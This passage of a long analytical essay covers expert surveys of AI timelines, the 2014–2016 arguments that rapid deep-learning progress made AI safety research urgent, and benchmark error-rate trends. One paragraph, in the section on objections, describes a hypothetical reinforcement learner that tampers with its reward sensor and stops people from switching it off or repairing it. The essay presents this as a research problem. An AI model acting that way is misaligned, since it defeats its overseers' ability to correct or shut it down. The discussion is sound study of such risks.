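| 2012 | Hanson and a few conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – |
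| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | – |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in last 2–3 years |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in last 5 years |
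| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Human-understandable explanation | Under 0.5% | – |

Hanson concluded that at current rates AI probably had at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries. If f is the share covered in twenty years and the pace stays the same, then

years left = 20 / f − 20

An answer of 10 percent implies 180 more years, 5 percent implies 380, and Cardie's 20 percent implies 80. In *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, AI Impacts, a project that collects evidence about AI forecasts, made this calculation for all the answers and got a median date of 2392, the same date that an answer of 5 percent in 2012 implies.

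AI Impacts points out that the calculation assumes a constant pace and treats AI as reaching human level when the median subfield does. Human-level AI might require only a few of the subfields, or it might depend on one that doesn't exist yet. The respondents also had to estimate progress as a fraction of the distance to human-level AI, which nobody had seen.

The assumption of a constant pace affects the estimate most. If progress instead doubled in speed every ten years, and the last twenty years covered 5 percent of the distance, the next decade would cover 6.7 percent, the one after it 13.3 percent and the third 26.7 percent. The remaining distance would take about 39 years instead of 380.

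It therefore matters a great deal whether people saw progress speeding up. The summary in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists only one respondent who did, but the table below it lists four. Up to 2014, Dollar was the only one. Of the four people who described the pace in 2015 and 2016, three said it had increased during the years when deep networks were spreading. Nobody on the list answered for machine image recognition, where the largest jump had occurred, since Meese studied human vision. The survey consists of only about a dozen conversations, and Hanson's early respondents mostly worked in fields that deep learning hadn't reached.

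Peter Norvig of Google, co-author of a standard AI textbook, agreed with Cardie and Faltings in August 2014. He told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. He thought programs still had a long way to go in answering deeper questions, but that search engines had far surpassed people at finding relevant pages.

Norvig's remark is compatible with Cardie's 20 percent. A speech recogniser can go from useless to handy when its error rate falls from half of all words to a tenth, though it may still be far from understanding speech as a person does. If people judge progress by what they can use, steady improvement will feel like a sudden leap when a system becomes usable. Deep learning also can't account for all the progress Norvig described, because Google's public translation service still used phrase-based methods in 2014.

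### The Müller and Bostrom survey

Two philosophers at Oxford directly asked a much larger group, whose members gave far earlier dates. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) defined high-level machine intelligence as AI that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that such AI would exist, assuming that science continued without major disruption. They could also choose "never".

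| Group | Asked | Replies | Median for 10% | Median for 50% | Median for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | November 2012 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | December 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | April 2013 | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
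| The 100 most cited authors in AI | May 2013 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 can be misleading. It is the same as the median for the group from the two general-intelligence conferences, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies and had gathered because they wanted to build such systems. The other three groups had medians of 2048 to 2050. The 2050 figure better represents the views of established AI researchers, though it comes from just 29 people.

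Opinions also varied widely within the groups. The overall mean for a 50 percent chance was 2081, because some people named very distant years. Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of the averages. Only 7 people answered "never" to the 50 percent question, but 28 did to the 90 percent question, so the overall median of 2075 for a 90 percent chance is somewhat too early.

Doubters may have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused, saying that talk of imminent superintelligence "shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". To check for this bias, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not answered. Three then replied, and their predicted dates weren't generally later than those of their groups. But three people are too few to infer much about the 379 who didn't reply.

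All four polls took place after the ImageNet result of October 2012, so they can't show what people thought just before it. The nearest comparison, a 2011 poll of 35 people at another Oxford conference, had a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence, which gives no clear sign of a shift. Respondents also didn't single out neural networks when choosing from a list the approaches that might contribute most. Cognitive science came first with 47.9 percent, and neural networks got 39.6 percent, a little behind two other approaches and just ahead of faster hardware.

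Assuming such machines would exist, respondents on average put the probability of a bad or extremely bad long-run outcome for humanity at 31 percent. Müller and Bostrom concluded that people should study the risks of superintelligence before it was too late. Their argument relied on the forecast dates, the stakes, and the lack of any compelling reason they knew of for progress to stop. It didn't require recent progress to have been fast. They cautioned that they had set out to measure opinion and had not produced well-founded predictions.

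### Why the answers disagreed

If experts' subfields have covered 5 or 10 percent of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years, it is odd for those experts to expect human-level AI in thirty or forty. Grace (2015) offered several possible explanations for this mismatch in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*

Hanson's sample was small and may have consisted mostly of people who worked in slow-moving subfields or were hard to impress. He asked them in conversation, and their answers agreed with his own view, so he may have influenced them. The people willing to answer one question may also differ from those willing to answer another.

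Another explanation is that people forecast differently depending on what they are asked. When asked for a date, they tend to take the inside view, which means thinking through the project itself. People usually predict this way when their own projects will finish, and they name dates that are much too early. Asking about past progress encourages the outside view, which extrapolates from how long similar things have taken. Grace describes the outside view as more accurate, so on this account Hanson's estimate of centuries is more trustworthy.

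Or people may use two different scales. A respondent might expect the share covered to grow exponentially but not call steady exponential growth "acceleration". In the example above, someone could answer "5 percent, no acceleration" and still expect human-level AI in about 39 years, close to the surveyed dates. Researchers might also have reasons to expect a speed-up that past progress doesn't show, or expect a few fast subfields to produce human-level AI without the rest. Finally, Grace allowed that one or all of the questions might be so difficult that the answers are meaningless.

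She wanted someone to put both questions to a larger group, and a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers did. AI Impacts extrapolated from 107 answers about past progress and got a median of 2056, the same as the median from the direct question about dates. So the type of question doesn't seem to produce the gap by itself. The implied median differed greatly with experience, from 2044 for people with less than ten years in their subfield to 2162 for the eight with at least twenty. Hanson had asked only people with at least twenty years' experience.

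That favours the explanations based on who answered. The four extra years of deep learning probably also contributed, since 67 percent of respondents in 2016 said that progress in their subfield was speeding up. The exact match of the two medians is probably partly luck, because other ways of asking about dates in the same survey gave less consistent results and there were only eight veterans.

### Six domains

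In an earlier study, from 2013, Grace collected measurements rather than opinions of how algorithms improve. She was then a visiting researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI. Algorithmic progress here means better performance on a fixed amount of computing hardware (MIRI, 2013). The study's purpose was to learn how quickly an AI might improve once its intelligence depended on software, not to forecast when such an AI would arrive.

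Chess programs had gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and roughly half of this came from better hardware. Go programs had gained about one stone, the unit of handicap, each year. The largest number anyone had factored into primes had grown by about 5.5 digits a year. Programs that solve satisfiability problems, a type of logic puzzle, had become 5 to 15 percent better each year, and some programs for planning and scheduling had doubled in speed each year. In physics simulations, hardware and software had contributed about equally. Overall, Grace estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, and that algorithms had improved mostly in small steps.

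In the sixth area, machine learning, she found "steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy", with faster recent progress on some vision tasks. Davis described in his email how this tends to happen. A trivial method gets a fair score. For example, a program that assumes a pronoun refers to the last thing mentioned is right 75 or 80 percent of the time. Moderate effort brings a clear improvement, and huge amounts of data and tuning bring a bit more. After that, each further gain takes a great deal of effort. He recalled a translation researcher whose system had a BLEU score of 0.37 when the competition had 0.35, and a colleague who assured him that two points were really hard to get.

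Grace warned that progress that slows by one measure always speeds up by some other measure. For example, the top-5 error of ImageNet winners fell by 9.4 percentage points in 2012 and then by 4.7, 5.0 and 3.1 points in the next three years, which looks like a slowdown. As a share of the previous winner's error, the same falls are 36, 29, 43 and 46 percent, which looks more like a speed-up. The better measure depends on what someone wants to know. Grace argued that in translation, a percentage point gained near 90 percent accuracy is probably more useful than one gained near 30 percent.

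She also expected well-defined scores to exaggerate the progress that people care about. It is easier to measure how well a speech recogniser works under particular conditions than to count the situations that matter to people in which it works well.

Most of her machine learning data came from the years before deep networks became dominant. The speech chart dated from 2009, the translation scores compared 2008 with 2009, and the image results came from the PASCAL VOC contests. She included the 2012 ImageNet result only as anecdotal evidence, from LeCun's email. Her finding of diminishing progress therefore mainly described the methods that deep networks were replacing. AI Impacts later added a note that, as of 2017, there had generally been more progress in machine learning since.

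## The argument that fast progress made safety work urgent, 2014 to 2016

Müller and Bostrom called for research into the risks of superintelligence without claiming that AI had sped up. From 2014 on, several scientists, a new research company and a large funder made similar calls and gave recent progress as a reason to start soon. They disagreed on how fast AI was moving and cited different achievements.

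### From Hawking's article to OpenAI

The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in 2014 that AI research was "progressing rapidly". Their article, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in The Independent, a British newspaper. As evidence they listed self-driving cars, a computer that had won the quiz show Jeopardy!, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They expected far greater advances in the coming decades. They knew of no physical law that would prevent machines from outthinking people, and they thought such machines might repeatedly improve their own design.

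The four then imagined a message from a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades. They argued that nobody would reply "call us when you get here", yet people were treating AI roughly this way, since only a few nonprofit institutes did serious research on the dangers. The comparison leaves out the main uncertainty, because people disagree about when AI will arrive, whereas the aliens give a date. The examples did little to settle that disagreement. Phone assistants depend on speech recognition, but the quiz-show computer and the self-driving cars of the time owed little to deep learning.

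*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in January, was more cautious. It followed a private conference on the future of AI organised by the institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark co-founded. The letter lists "remarkable successes" in speech recognition, image classification, machine translation, autonomous vehicles, walking robots and question answering. It describes AI research as "progressing steadily" and does not claim that the field had sped up. But it gives a reason to expect faster progress later. Once a technology makes money, even a small improvement is worth a lot, which attracts more investment. The signatories called research on making AI robust and beneficial "both important and timely".

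More than 11,000 people eventually signed, among them Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Sutskever, whose work had produced many of the results. Signing did not require anyone to believe that advanced AI would arrive soon. Francesca Rossi, Margaret Boden, Murray Shanahan and Henry Kautz also signed, and all four told Hanson, in his informal survey, that in twenty years AI or their part of it had covered only 5 or 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability.

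Open Philanthropy, an American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, considered what the signatures meant in an early review, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Its staff weren't sure that the signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. If they did, the staff reasoned, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they didn't, they had apparently signed without engaging with the question, which was also a reason for concern because the people best placed to examine it were not doing so. This reasoning makes it too easy to count a signature as support for concern, because a signatory could have thought about loss of control, judged it remote, and signed for the letter's nearer-term proposals.

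Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge University, linked pace and urgency much more directly. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), under the heading "Why now?", he wrote that deep learning and other statistical methods had brought rapid improvements on problems where progress used to be very slow, such as image and speech recognition. He wrote that effects on society "that seemed far away now suddenly seem pressing", and discussed mostly lost jobs, legal liability and autonomous weapons. He still thought human-level AI was at least decades away and possibly centuries, "but we need that time" to learn how to understand and control such systems.

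OpenAI launched in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company, with $1 billion committed by its funders. Its founding statement said that people had once expected solving chess to lead to human-level intelligence, but that the solution, a search through a huge number of moves, was much less general than they had hoped (OpenAI, 2015). Deep learning, however, had given outstanding results in recognising objects, translating text and recognising speech. The founders still called current systems' abilities "impressive but narrow". They found it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, because AI had surprised people so often. They wanted a leading institution in place by then that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests.

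MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes OpenAI's founders' wish for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website now lacks the word "safely". In *The OpenAI Mission*, founder Greg Brockman later gave a more personal reason for joining: as deep learning grew more powerful, he realised that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, might arrive within his lifetime.

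The boldest and least supported claim about the speed of progress came from *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015*, a year-end review for the Future of Life Institute. In it, Mallah (2015) wrote that people in the field acknowledged that progress was "accelerating year by year", but he gave no measurements. He did observe that most new work built on work from earlier in the same year, whereas references in most other fields span decades, but this may only mean that AI researchers publish quickly. His examples included a network that learned new Atari games faster because it had already learned others, and a program that did as well as the average American 11th-grade student on geometry questions from the SAT, a college entrance exam. He also expected a program to dominate the game of Go in 2016, and in March of that year one beat a top player.

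### Karnofsky's 10 percent

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, estimated a chance of at least 10 percent that transformative AI would exist within twenty years. He gave the estimate in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), when he explained why the organisation was about to make AI risk a major priority. None of the people discussed above put a number on the chance that advanced AI would arrive soon.

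By transformative AI he meant, roughly, AI that causes a change at least as big as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A more detailed definition gives three ways to qualify:

- AI could do everything that human scientists do in developing a technology that brings about such a change.
- It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people.
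- Or AI itself could be the main cause of the change, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

AI might therefore be transformative while lacking many human abilities, so Karnofsky's claim is easier to satisfy than a prediction of human-level AI.

He was "fairly (not highly) confident" that the most thorough possible investigation would give an estimate of at least 10 percent, and highly confident that it would give at least 1 percent. The twenty years run until 2036, so nobody can fully score the estimate yet.

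Karnofsky looked first at expert surveys and trends, and found neither very informative. He thought most survey respondents answered off the cuff. Their dates could be too early, because people who agree to answer such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late, because they may extrapolate from past progress without allowing for the money and researchers now entering the field. Trend estimates suggested that an affordable computer might already match the processing power of a human brain, but this is little help in predicting when anyone will know how to program one. He gave more weight to his own discussions with researchers about what deep learning had achieved and what was still missing.

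Those discussions centred on two hypotheses about how AI advances. The first was that progress requires a very large number of specialised insights. Reading the scientific literature, choosing a good question and designing an experiment might each require a fundamentally different algorithm, so a breakthrough in one would do little for the others. The second was that a few widely applicable methods might bring rapid progress on nearly all intellectual tasks, which fits the idea that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms with slight changes. Karnofsky thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either hypothesis. Most earlier progress in AI had seemed to come from specialised insights, but he thought deep learning was evidence that widely applicable breakthroughs were possible.

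Daniel Dewey, a researcher whom Open Philanthropy had hired to map the field, compiled the evidence:

- In image recognition, the error rates of ImageNet winners fell sharply between 2010 and 2015.
- In speech recognition, error rates on Switchboard fell sharply in 2011 and had halved again by 2015.
- In Go, a program called AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in four games out of five in March 2016.
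- Researchers were applying deep learning to a growing range of other tasks, including Atari games, image captions, translation and answering questions.

Karnofsky admitted that systems in the last group had not often performed as well as people. He was also unsure that AlphaGo's win should count as surprising, given how much money and hardware had gone into it. The list fairly placed translation among the new applications rather than the main successes. Its speech comparison was less careful, because it matched Microsoft's 2011 network only with a Gaussian system trained on the same data and left out Microsoft's stronger Gaussian system.

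Dewey's list leaves out self-driving cars and the Jeopardy! win by IBM's Watson, both of which Hawking and colleagues had cited. Open Philanthropy chose examples that its technical advisers thought were impressive, significant or surprising to academic researchers, and these two didn't qualify. This was a sensible way to avoid being misled by publicity, but a list of surprising successes can't show how common they were. If robotic grasping or common-sense reasoning had made no progress, for example, it would not have appeared on the list.

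Karnofsky's main advisers were three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three others they wrote a document on the "core open problems" of AI, meaning kinds of human reasoning that researchers had not reproduced. From their discussions Karnofsky concluded that the number of such problems was not clearly large, that many might have overlapping solutions, and that none clearly required decades of trial and error. One to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough. The advisers' combined view pointed to a chance of 10 percent or more of transformative AI within twenty years.

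Karnofsky acknowledged that most of the support for the estimate therefore came from private conversations, and he did not expect outsiders to find it very convincing. The advisers were his friends, were early in their careers and, by his own account, were not a representative sample. Amodei had worked at the Baidu laboratory behind Deep Speech 2, one of the systems that Dewey cites. People who work on a successful method may well be the best judges of what it can do next, but they are also likely to see open problems as ones that the method can solve. Karnofsky admitted that there could be many core problems his advisers hadn't thought of.

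He said he could have gone well below 10 percent if the list of core problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had given lower odds. He also said he could tell 10 percent apart from smaller probabilities. He gave no more than a 5 percent chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years, because he could point to several slow steps that had to come first. He couldn't identify any clear obstacle of this kind for AI. This difference is real, but it may partly reflect how little anyone knew about what advanced AI would require, since obstacles are easier to list when people understand how to make a product.

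### What changed Karnofsky's mind about AI risk

Karnofsky began to worry about AI mainly for reasons other than fast progress. He traces his change of mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long Open Philanthropy document from 2016. He had known since 2007 about the argument that a powerful AI might have goals that conflict with human ones. He found it interesting but assumed that the relevant experts must have strong counterarguments, since hardly any of them endorsed it. In 2012 he published a long critique of MIRI, which had done the most to promote the argument. His best guess at the experts' counterargument was that people could build AI as a "tool", which gives answers, instead of an "agent", which acts on its own.

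After moving to San Francisco in 2013, Karnofsky met more people who worked in AI and found that their colleagues mostly had no concrete reasons for dismissing the risk, but were uninterested or afraid of seeming unserious. His "most dramatic update" came with *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about how machines much smarter than people could escape human control. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, Russell agreed with part of it, and Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. The Future of Life Institute's conference in early 2015 also changed his views substantially. He did not read the open letter as a clear endorsement of Bostrom, but reports from the conference convinced him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

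Deep learning is one of the lesser factors, and its rapid progress is only part of why it matters. Karnofsky had hoped that people could see how an AI reached its conclusions, and that tools would be easier to build than agents. Deep learning made the first look unlikely, because nobody can easily read a system's reasoning from millions of weights. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a reward, made the second look unlikely.

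The pace of progress had more influence on how much Open Philanthropy did about the risk. During 2015 Karnofsky also changed his mind about how soon transformative AI might arrive, which made the cause more appealing still. In a companion essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he explains that twenty years counts as "urgent" for a philanthropist because new fields and organisations take a long time to grow. He would still have funded work on the risk if the chance of transformative AI within twenty years had been negligible, but with lower priority.

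### The argument in numbered steps

Nobody in these years wrote the whole argument down as a list of premises. Put together from their documents, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Between 2010 and 2015, AI improved faster than most informed people had expected.
2. Much of the improvement came from one method, deep learning, which worked in several fields.
3. This makes it more likely that a few widely applicable methods are enough for transformative AI.
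4. There is therefore a real chance, perhaps 10 percent, that transformative AI will arrive within about twenty years.
5. Transformative AI could do enormous harm if people misuse it or lose control of it.
6. Preventing this harm takes many years, because people have to do the research, train specialists and build institutions.
7. Some useful work is already possible, and too few people are doing it.
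8. So more people should start now.

The benchmark results bear directly only on premises 1 and 2. Premise 3 is an inference from those two, and premise 4 needs further assumptions about how quickly researchers would find the remaining methods. Premises 5 to 7 don't depend on the benchmark results. Someone can accept every result in Dewey's list and still reject the conclusion, for example because they think safety work can't be useful until people know what advanced AI will look like.

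### How strong is the evidence from three fields?

A toy calculation shows how premise 3 works. All the numbers in it are invented for illustration, and Karnofsky made no such calculation. Suppose that in 2010 someone gives a 20 percent probability to the "few methods" hypothesis and 80 percent to "many insights". They think that a success like deep learning's would have a 60 percent chance of occurring if few methods are enough, but only a 20 percent chance if AI needs many insights. Bayes' rule then gives

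P(few methods | success) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 = 0.43

Evidence that is three times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other has raised the first hypothesis's probability from 20 to 43 percent. This is a big change, but "many insights" is still more likely.

Applying the rule three times, once each for speech, images and translation, would be correct only if, under each hypothesis, success in one field did not change the chance of success in the next. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 4 by 3 three times would then give 27 to 4, or 87 percent.

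Speech, translation and image recognition were far from independent fields. They shared hardware, training methods and some researchers, since Hinton worked on both speech and images, and Sutskever on both images and translation. Suppose that AI does need many insights, but that graphics processors had just become fast enough for neural networks to do well at pattern recognition. After the success in speech, someone who believed that AI needs many insights would have expected success with photographs too, so seeing it would have given them little reason to change their mind.

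So the later successes should get smaller ratios. If the three fields contribute factors of 3, 1.3 and 1.1, the odds become 4.3 to 4, or 52 percent. To see what difference this makes to the date, suppose also that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years is 25 percent if few methods are enough and 2 percent if AI needs many insights:

| Evidence counted | Odds multiplied by | Probability that few methods are enough | Chance of transformative AI within 20 years |
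|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% | 7% |
| One success | 3 | 43% | 12% |
| Three successes, treated as independent | 27 | 87% | 22% |
| Three successes, allowing for overlap | 4.3 | 52% | 14% |

Treating the three fields as independent adds 8 percentage points to the final figure without any new evidence. One method's success in all three fields does favour "few methods", whereas three unrelated breakthroughs would have favoured "many insights". But it is a mistake to count the shared method as a sign of generality and then count each field's success again as separate evidence.

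One can also dispute how likely the success was under "many insights". All three tasks turn one kind of pattern into labels or words, with a huge number of correct examples to learn from. A person could believe that one method is enough for all such tasks but that planning an experiment needs something else entirely. They would then find the success almost as likely under either hypothesis about AI as a whole. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2 instead of 3, the probability of "few methods" rises only from 20 to 23 percent.

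The people who made the argument were not independent of each other either. Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were advisers to the Cambridge centre that Ó hÉigeartaigh directed, according to CSER's *Complacency in the Face of AI Risk*. Dewey wrote the Future of Life Institute's research priorities with Russell and Tegmark before he compiled the examples for Karnofsky. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants and then became co-chair of OpenAI. Such ties are normal in a small field and don't make any of them wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of separate investigations would have been.

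### Urgency without fast progress

The case for early safety work can be made without premises 1 to 4. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) make it in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the article behind the open letter. They argue that the probability of success in building human-level AI "need not be high, merely nonnegligible" to justify a modest investment in safety research, just as people buy home insurance although their house will probably never burn down. They thought few people could be very sure that the probability was negligible, since experts had been badly wrong about other technologies. Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

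The Rutherford example shows that experts can be wrong when they confidently dismiss a technology, though not that they usually are. It would be just as easy to list technologies that experts wrongly expected. But Russell and colleagues only needed to show that the chance of such an error was not close to zero.

This version also depends on how long preparation takes. If the work takes P years, starting d years later leaves the world unprepared for d extra years. The cost of waiting is

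P(AI arrives in the d years after an early start would have finished) × the harm that preparation would have prevented

If preparation takes 15 years, people who start in 2016 finish in 2031, and those who start in 2026 finish in 2041. If Karnofsky's 10 percent is spread evenly over twenty years, and the yearly chance stays the same afterwards, the chance that transformative AI arrives between 2031 and 2041 is about 5 percent. With his lower figure of 1 percent, it is about 0.5 percent. If the harm could include human extinction, even a 0.5 percent chance might justify a good deal of work, but a 5 percent chance justifies much more. Evidence of fast progress can therefore affect how much work people should do, even if they should do some in any case.

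Karnofsky was unwilling to rely on the stakes alone. He had argued against Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands money by citing a tiny chance of a gigantic payoff. He also rejected the reasoning that a probability must be fairly high because nobody can prove that it is low. He therefore worked hard to show that his 10 percent came from an investigation, and the evidence from deep learning mattered more to him than it did to Russell and colleagues.

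### Objections from AI researchers

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, made the most quoted objection. He compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He said such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, so "I don't know how to productively work on that". Karnofsky thought Ng might be right about some kinds of advanced AI, but had found no systematic argument for such long timelines and knew of many qualified researchers who disagreed.

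This deals with Ng's dates better than with his point about productive work. Karnofsky had once given a lot of weight to the idea that safety research would be useless because future AI would work so differently. He changed his mind partly because the idea is weaker if transformative AI could arrive within twenty years, and partly because researchers had shown him problems they could already study. In one, which concerns reinforcement learning, a program that learns to get high scores in Atari games maximises a reward signal. A more capable system outside a game might learn to get the highest reward by tampering with the sensor that reports it, and by preventing people from switching it off or repairing it. Researchers can try to design learning systems that avoid this without knowing exactly what advanced AI will look like. Karnofsky still conceded that work on such a distant technology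 "could easily be futile".

After AlphaGo's victory in March 2016, Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI laboratory, argued that people and animals do most of their learning without labels or rewards, and that nobody yet knew how to build machines that learn well in this way. In his essay, Karnofsky mentions unsupervised learning, the technical name for this, as a problem that could prove very hard and slow progress dramatically, but he replies in effect that nobody should confidently expect such a slowdown. LeCun's objection is stronger than Ng's because it identifies what is missing, but it gives no basis for judging whether finding it would take five years or fifty.

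In 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) when they expected superintelligence. Most of those who replied said it was more than 25 years away, and others said it would never arrive. He took this as evidence that experts did not see it as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered that someone can expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years and still worry about it. Their argument was stronger, because Etzioni had asked about dates and drawn a conclusion about danger. His results do count against the claim that most experts thought superintelligence was close.

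Other critics pointed to past "false alarms", when AI researchers had predicted far too much. Karnofsky accepted that this had happened at least once, before the mid-1970s, and that Open Philanthropy might well have believed the predictions at the time. But he saw little sign of it since then, and thought researchers had mostly been careful. Some people said that such an extreme event needed extreme evidence. He replied that changes of this size do happen, since the industrial revolution had occurred within the past 300 years. That is a fair reply to someone who calls the idea absurd, but two such changes in ten thousand years would not by themselves suggest a 10 percent chance in the next twenty.

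The most detailed objection came from Tom Dietterich, the president of the AAAI, and Eric Horvitz, who directed a Microsoft research laboratory. In *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), they described "slow, yet steady progress" on separate "wedges" of intelligence such as speech recognition, vision and planning, but surprisingly little progress on general intelligence. They also doubted that a machine could set off an intelligence explosion by redesigning itself, because some problems in learning and reasoning need so much computation that cleverer design may not help, though they allowed that self-improvement might bring significant jumps in ability.

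Karnofsky's two hypotheses offer a reply to Dietterich and Horvitz. If each wedge needs its own insights, progress on several of them is little evidence about general ability. But if one method is behind the progress on many wedges, general ability might improve quickly after seeming to stand still for a long time. Horvitz himself later wrote in a *Science* editorial, "AI, People, and Society", that deep learning had brought "surprising jumps" in pattern recognition, but that many human abilities still mystified AI scientists. The reply shows only that the wedges might add up to something general, so Dietterich and Horvitz could fairly ask for evidence that this was starting to happen.

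The two sides were closer on what to do. Dietterich and Horvitz wanted researchers to concentrate on nearer dangers, including software bugs, cyberattacks, and systems that follow instructions too literally, such as a car that drives at 125 miles an hour because its passenger asked to reach the airport as quickly as possible. They pointed out that a system doesn't need to be very intelligent to be dangerous if people let it control weapons or financial markets. Some of the research they proposed, such as making systems behave well in situations their designers did not foresee, was also on Karnofsky's list. Both had signed the open letter and supported scholarly work on superintelligence. But they judged the risk of losing control of AI to be "very small and far in the future", which is hard to reconcile with making that risk a funder's top priority in 2016.

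## Whether progress had really sped up

The pace-of-progress argument starts from the claim that AI improved surprisingly fast between 2010 and 2015. Mallah went further in a review of 2015 and claimed that progress was accelerating, but gave no measurements. The benchmark scores provide some, but whether they show a speed-up depends on the unit used and the years compared.

### One series in three units

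The ImageNet winners' error rates come from Russakovsky and colleagues for 2010 to 2014 and from He and colleagues for 2015. The yearly fall in the logarithm of the error rate is ln(last year's error rate / this year's error rate), so a fall of 0.69 means half as many mistakes.

| Year | Top-5 error | Fall in percentage points | Fall in the logarithm | Photographs per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
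| 2010 | 28.2% | – | – | 3.5 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 0.09 | 3.9 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 9.4 | 0.45 | 6.1 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 4.7 | 0.34 | 8.5 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 5.0 | 0.56 | 14.9 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 0.63 | 28.0 |

The same six error rates show different trends depending on how progress is measured. In percentage points, progress peaked in 2012 and then slowed, but in logarithms it dipped in 2013 and then passed the 2012 figure. The number of photographs per mistake grew by 2.2 in 2012 and by 13.1 in 2015, which looks explosive.

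Measured in percentage points, a fall in error from 28 to 26 percent is as big as a fall from 4 to 2 percent. This measure is useful for estimating how many mistakes a system will make on a thousand photographs, but it is a poor way to judge pace because the error can't fall below zero. Once the winning error was down to 6.7 percent, no later winner could repeat the 9.4-point fall of 2012, however good the research.

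Measuring progress by the logarithm of the error rate treats every halving of the error as an equal step. Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that going from 94.99 to 99.99 percent accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89 to 94 percent, though both are gains of five points. The natural logarithm of the error rate falls by 6.2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. But halvings may not be equal steps either. The pictures still misclassified after each halving are probably harder, so a steady fall in the logarithm may require ever more skill. Or a few related faults may cause many of the remaining mistakes, so that one repair removes half of them.

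The logarithm is still the better unit for judging pace, since it doesn't build in a slowdown. Even by that measure, progress slowed after 2015. The logarithm of the winning error fell by 0.23 a year from 2015 to 2017, less than half the average of the previous three years, and the error reached 2.25 percent in 2017. AI Index (2021), a yearly report from Stanford University, found that performance was starting to flatten on some of the largest vision benchmarks and called for harder ones.

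### Switchboard since 1995

The series for speech is longer but less consistent, because the figures for 1995 and 2004 come from different recordings. Saon and colleagues give the results up to 2004 and for 2015, and the 2011 result is from Microsoft's deep network. *WER are we?*, a volunteer-maintained list of results, gives a word error rate of 5.1 percent for a Microsoft system from August 2017. The best published result in 2022 was 4.3 percent, according to *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022).

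| Period | Word error rate | Fall per year in points | Fall per year in the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
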